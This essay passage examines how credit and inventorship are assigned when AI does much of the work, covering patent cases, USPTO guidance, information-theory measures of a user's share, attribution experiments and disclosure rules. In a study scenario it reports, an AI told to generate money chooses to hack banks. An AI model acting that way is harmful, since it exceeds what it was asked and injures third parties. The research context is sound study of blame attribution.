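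According to ThePrint, Thaler has sought patents in 18 jurisdictions and has clearly succeeded only in South Africa. South Africa doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent before granting one, so its decision carries little weight on inventorship. The Indian Patent Office refused his application in April 2026. In *The Thaler Decision in India*, Borthakur argues that the office defended existing law only by reaffirming its assumptions about creativity, agency and legal personality.

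Because Thaler insisted that he wasn't the inventor, these courts didn't have to decide whether someone in his position could be. The UK judges said the case might have gone differently if he had claimed to have invented the products using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further and allowed a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. German law can apparently recognise a person as an inventor even when a machine has contributed a great deal, so inventorship there depends less on someone first forming a complete idea in their mind.

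### Who conceives when a model proposes the solution

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office first issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. It used a test for joint inventors, asking whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. Stating a problem or recognising a good answer was generally not enough, but a person could qualify by designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution or by significantly changing the result. In one of the Office's examples, two engineers asked a model to design a transmission for a toy car. They were not inventors of the design it produced, but became inventors after they experimented with that design and altered the casing.

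In November 2025 the Office withdrew and replaced that guidance. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment and research databases, and under it the only question is whether a person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. The Office dropped the significant contribution test for one person working with AI, because a model can't be a joint inventor, but kept it for cases in which several people claim to have invented something together.

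The comparison with laboratory equipment works for a model that predicts how a chemist's molecule will behave, but less well for one that supplies the molecule. Suppose a chemist asks for a compound that blocks a certain protein, and the model returns one exact structure with instructions for making it. The chemist had a goal, but American courts have long held that suggesting a result without the means of achieving it is not invention. Patent law also does not recognise the model as having a mind that can form an idea.

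The chemist might conceive the compound by reading the answer, since from then on the chemist has a definite and complete idea of it. But a person who reads another chemist's notebook also gets a complete idea, and patent law calls this deriving an invention, not conceiving it. Thaler's opponents could answer that here there is no other inventor to derive it from. American law defines an inventor as an individual who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and Plunkett's patent shows that recognising something nobody planned can make a person an inventor.

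Plunkett's case supports the chemist best when the model's answer leaves something to work out. If the model returns ten thousand structures and the chemist sees that a rejected one could treat a different disease, the chemist has supplied the idea of that use. If the model names the compound, its use and the dose, and a technician only confirms them, a person has little left to conceive. Under the Office's current test, that invention may have no inventor and so no valid American patent. A company could still patent a later improvement that its own chemists devised.

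The people who trained the model have a claim to inventorship only in unusual cases, because a team that builds a general chemistry model knows nothing about the compound. A team might have conceived part of the solution if it built the model for this protein and designed it around a particular way of blocking the protein.

Patent examiners rarely investigate inventorship, because they normally presume that the people named on the application are the inventors. A rival is more likely to raise it years later, as Barr did. American courts then require evidence beyond the inventor's own word, since conception happens in the mind. Burroughs Wellcome used its draft application as that evidence. A company whose chemists worked with a model would need dated notes and saved exchanges showing what they had thought of before the model answered.

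## Measuring and crediting the human share when AI does most of the work, 2020 to 2026

Dated notes can show which ideas came from a company's chemists, but not how large a share of the result those ideas make up. Some researchers have tried to quantify a user's share using information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### Counting the user's share in bits

Information theory starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. If Y is the output and p(y) is the probability of each possible version, the entropy is

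H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle it. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Learning the user's input X normally reduces uncertainty about the output Y. The reduction is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty before learning X and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. The user's share is the fraction of uncertainty removed, I(X;Y)/H(Y).

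Suppose an image model draws white, blue, pink or yellow cakes, decorated with either roses or ribbons. Users ask for each colour equally often and always get it, while the model picks the decoration at random. There are eight equally likely cakes, so H(Y) is 3 bits. Someone who has read the prompt is unsure only about the decoration, which is 1 bit. The prompt determines the other 2 bits, so the users' share is 2/3.

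This is close to a mathematical version of the control criterion, because a feature that doesn't vary with the prompt adds nothing to the users' share. But the share depends on what counts as input. If users also type in the seed, their input fixes the whole picture and their share rises to 100 percent, although none of them could have picked a seed to get roses. Mutual information includes every kind of dependence, so measuring control requires leaving the seed out of X.

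### Scoring a single text

The share in the cake example is an average over many users. Xie and Qi's team adapted the idea to single texts in a 2024 paper, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They replace entropy with the improbability of one text y, which is I(y) = −log p(y), and define the human contribution as

φ = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

where I(y|x) is the text's improbability once the model has received the user's input x. A language model gives a probability for each next word or part of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. If a model would write a certain sentence unprompted about once in a million times (20 bits), and once in 32 times with the user's prompt (5 bits), the user's contribution is 15/20, or 75 percent.

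To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 8,000 news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They asked language models either to polish the full text or to write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. The score fell as the input shrank, as expected, since a title contains less information than an article. Comparison with people's judgments is a better test. Three annotators judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution, and the measure's scores matched their choices about 96 percent of the time. However, the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the test left out the close cases that people are most likely to argue about.

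They also scored real conversations with ChatGPT, using another model's probabilities because OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT's. One request to edit or rewrite a text scored 92.86 percent, and one for creative writing scored 16.14 percent.

The score does not depend on who wrote the input. Someone who pastes in another person's poem and asks for a light polish gets the same score as the poet would. Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality, and note that selecting and editing the output may matter for copyright.

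The model's defaults also affect the score. Suppose 90 percent of a model's cakes are white and 1 percent are blue when nobody mentions a colour, and the model always produces the colour requested. Asking for a white cake then contributes 0.15 bits, and asking for a blue one contributes 6.6 bits. The difference is reasonable as a measure of how much the word changed the output, but both users chose the colour equally deliberately.

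### Eleven bits or 1,248

Jason Allen went through 624 rounds with Midjourney, each producing four pictures. The amount of information his choices could carry depends on whether each choice affected the next round. If he had simply picked one of the 2,496 pictures at the end, that choice could have carried at most log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3 bits. If he had picked one of the four pictures in each round and that choice had steered the next round, each choice could have carried 2 bits, for a total of 1,248 bits.

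Specifying ten features, each with four equally likely versions, takes 20 bits. Ten steering choices could determine all ten features, but one final selection can't. A choice conveys less information if the next round keeps only part of what the user picked, as Midjourney's variations did. Both totals also leave out the words of Allen's prompts.

An image file of one megabyte contains 8 million bits, so 1,248 bits of selection would give Allen a share of at most about 0.016 percent. A photographer's share would be no larger. Choosing among a thousand camera positions, a thousand moments and a hundred exposure settings takes fewer than 27 bits, and most of the information in the file describes leaves, wrinkles and grain that nobody chose. Since nearly every photographer would fail this test of authorship, it can't show that Allen wasn't an author.

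A count of bits doesn't reflect how much each detail matters. The direction a singer faces may take 1 bit and the texture of the curtain behind her 10,000, though a viewer would notice the singer first. Someone would have to decide which features matter before calculating the user's share of them, and information theory provides no basis for that decision.

### Edits, regions and goals

Measures based on editing have a similar weakness. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) lists several from machine translation research, including one that divides the number of edits by the length of the text. By that measure, deleting "not" from a twenty-word sentence is a 5 percent change, yet it reverses the meaning.

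Other researchers record the process instead of comparing texts. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) presents Roop, a system that links each step of an editing session to the region of the picture it affected. This fits the way courts have treated pictures better, because a person can claim the mask and credit the shadows to the model. The paper also cites earlier studies that found people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

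A record of edits can still miss where the user's wishes came from. Suppose a baker asks a model for help with an advertisement, the model suggests mentioning home delivery, and the baker then writes "mention home delivery". Xie's measure would count those words as the baker's contribution. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes CoTrace, a method for catching such cases. CoTrace breaks the goal of a collaboration into separate requirements and traces who introduced or influenced each one during the conversation.

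Researchers applied CoTrace to 638 records of real collaborations. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), their findings suggest that AI has limited influence on the overall direction but a larger role in detailed requirements and small decisions, which users don't always recognise. These users resemble clients more than draughtsmen, and may sincerely overstate their share of the work.

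*When No One Owns the Judgment* also argues that no trace can determine whether a contribution should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible for harm. The answers depend on the norms of the setting, and experiments can at least show what norms people hold.

### Calling the same system a tool or an agent

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an AI model, for $432,500. Christie's had estimated $10,000 and had advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, the Paris collective that selected, printed and sold the picture, received all the money, though it had apparently used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist.

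Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, turned this case into two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about an artwork made with AI and divided responsibility among the AI and four human roles:

- The artist trained the system.
- The curator chose the final picture and took it to auction.
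- The technologist created the learning algorithm.
- The crowd made the pictures on which the system trained.

For some participants the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and for others it infringed copyright and led to a fine. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI as more human-like than was typical gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, while the rest gave it an average of 3.03.

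The second experiment (about 320 participants, inferred from the reported statistics) tested whether a description could cause such a difference. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an AI artist. With the agent description, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and the technologist and less to the human artist. They divided money in the same pattern, whether it was an award or a fine. In both versions, they held the human artist most accountable, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

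The agent version described the AI in human-like language and also had it taking independent actions, so participants may have reasonably concluded that the artist did less. The result therefore doesn't show that wording alone changes people's judgments, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The experiment does suggest that Christie's way of advertising the portrait made Obvious look less deserving of the price.

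### Less credit for the same contribution

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 knowledge workers to imagine writing something with a partner at a large technology company. They randomly described the partner as an "AI system" or a human "colleague", and the text as academic, professional or technical. Participants then rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved, depending on the type and amount of contribution and on who had taken the initiative.

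All three factors affected the ratings, but the AI consistently received less credit than the colleague for an equivalent contribution. The control criterion can't explain this gap, because the partner determined as much of the text in both cases. Participants said they had considered the quality of the contributions, their personal values and the technology itself. Some may have treated credit as a reward, which a program can't enjoy. If so, the credit withheld from the AI doesn't automatically belong to the user.

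People also don't always disclose what they think they should. In earlier experiments by Draxler and others, described by He and colleagues, people wrote postcards to a friend. They were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's, even though they didn't consider themselves authors of the AI's text. In one experiment, 61.5 percent nevertheless thought disclosure should be mandatory.

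### When credit falls and blame doesn't

In an experiment with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, participants assigned credit and blame in clearly different ways. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told them about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

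The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

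Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the ratings for posts written without AI. Participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

Using a standard model therefore reduced Robin's credit in all three countries in the table but didn't significantly reduce the blame in any of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others that may explain this. The theory links blame for unintended harm to a person's duty and ability to prevent it, and Robin could have read the post properly before publishing it, however it was written. One American participant wrote that anyone who publishes something under their own name is responsible for it.

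The credit participants gave Robin for using the personalised model is harder to justify. Robin's earlier writing may have shaped the post's style and supplied some of its ideas, but Robin did no more work on this post than the user of a standard model. Participants seem to have counted past effort as part of Robin's contribution to this post.

Blame can shift to the machine when the machine chooses the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI tells a person to generate money and the person independently decides to hack banks. The 86 participants gave the person an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25. They also rated the person higher on foreseeability, by 80 to 32. When the person asked for money and the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the AI more than the person.

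This suggests that people distinguish between setting a general goal and choosing how to achieve it, much as Ginsburg and Budiardjo distinguish a general idea from a detailed creative plan. It doesn't contradict the experiment with Robin, because Robin personally published the post. Findings on whether people blame machines less than humans are mixed, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

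### A proof with three authors and a model

Participants in these experiments judged short, invented stories. In November 2026 three computer scientists had to decide how to describe their own part in a major result.

The result concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose an engineer has to connect towns A, B and C, and a cable would cost 3 million between A and B, 4 million between B and C, and 6 million between A and C. The cheapest network uses the first two cables and costs 7 million. A linear-time algorithm does only about twice as much work when the network is twice as large. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices, and one without random choices that was very slightly slower than linear. For decades they had tried to find a linear-time algorithm that made no random choices.

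Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented their algorithm on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had spent roughly two years on the problem, quoted their account the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had then carefully verified the treatment before simplifying and clarifying it.

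*Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), a paper on a related problem, contains a more common kind of disclosure. It reports that two AI models helped check and review the results and draft, edit and typeset the text. Khanna and his co-authors reversed part of this arrangement by checking the model's results themselves.

Measuring the text would misrepresent the human authors' work. If they rewrote most of the model's proof to make it clearer, a count of edits would attribute most of the paper to them, even though they credit the model with the main ideas. A measure of the information in their first prompt might attribute almost nothing to them, because stating a famous problem takes only a few words. Neither number would reflect the value of their checking, which can require great expertise without changing the text.

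Copyright protects expression, so if the three wrote the final explanation themselves, they could own the text while disclaiming the main ideas. Mathematicians, however, give credit chiefly for ideas. By disclaiming them, the three give up the kind of credit that probably matters most to their colleagues, which makes their statement more believable than a claim in their own favour.

The phrase "minimal human intellectual intervention" suggests that another team would have got the same proof by giving the model only the problem. Rerunning the model with and without the three researchers' instructions would test this better. If it succeeded equally often both ways, their instructions made little difference to the discovery, but they would still deserve credit for making the proof easier to understand and confirming that it was right.

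### What journals, software projects and awards require

Journals' authorship rules don't fit well when AI does most of the work. In early 2025, He and colleagues found that many publishers required authors to acknowledge the use of AI but didn't allow them to list it as an author. *Nature*'s reason was that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", which a language model can't bear. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, required authors both to make substantial intellectual contributions and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper.

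Khanna, Putterman and Song could meet both of the Association's requirements if verifying and simplifying a difficult proof counts as a substantial contribution, which it reasonably could. The model supplied the main ideas but can't be held responsible for errors. Readers can therefore learn from a list of human authors whom to hold responsible, but they need the disclosure to learn where the ideas came from.

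Many disclosures are too brief to show what the AI did. Draft One, a program that helps American police officers write reports, requires the officer to tick a box saying that AI was involved, but the tick doesn't show whether the program corrected the spelling or described the arrest. *CreditMap* proposes a detailed ledger of who contributed what to a piece of research. In a test with 250 questions about where contributions had come from, 94 percent could be answered correctly from the full ledger and 18 percent from a standard list of contributor roles. None could be answered from a yes-or-no disclosure, which leaves out the details the questions asked for. The paper's evidence that reviewers would find the ledger fairer is weak, because AI models played the reviewers.

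Software projects have set stricter and more varied rules. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, accept such code but ask contributors to name the AI tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by". Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code. The two lines identify the tool and the person responsible for the code, but they do not show which parts the tool wrote.

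In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of an Oscar nomination, but that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. It did not say how to measure this. The Recording Academy's 2023 rules for the Grammys are more precise. Only human creators can win, and their contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song written by a person and sung by an AI voice can therefore compete as a composition but not as a vocal performance.
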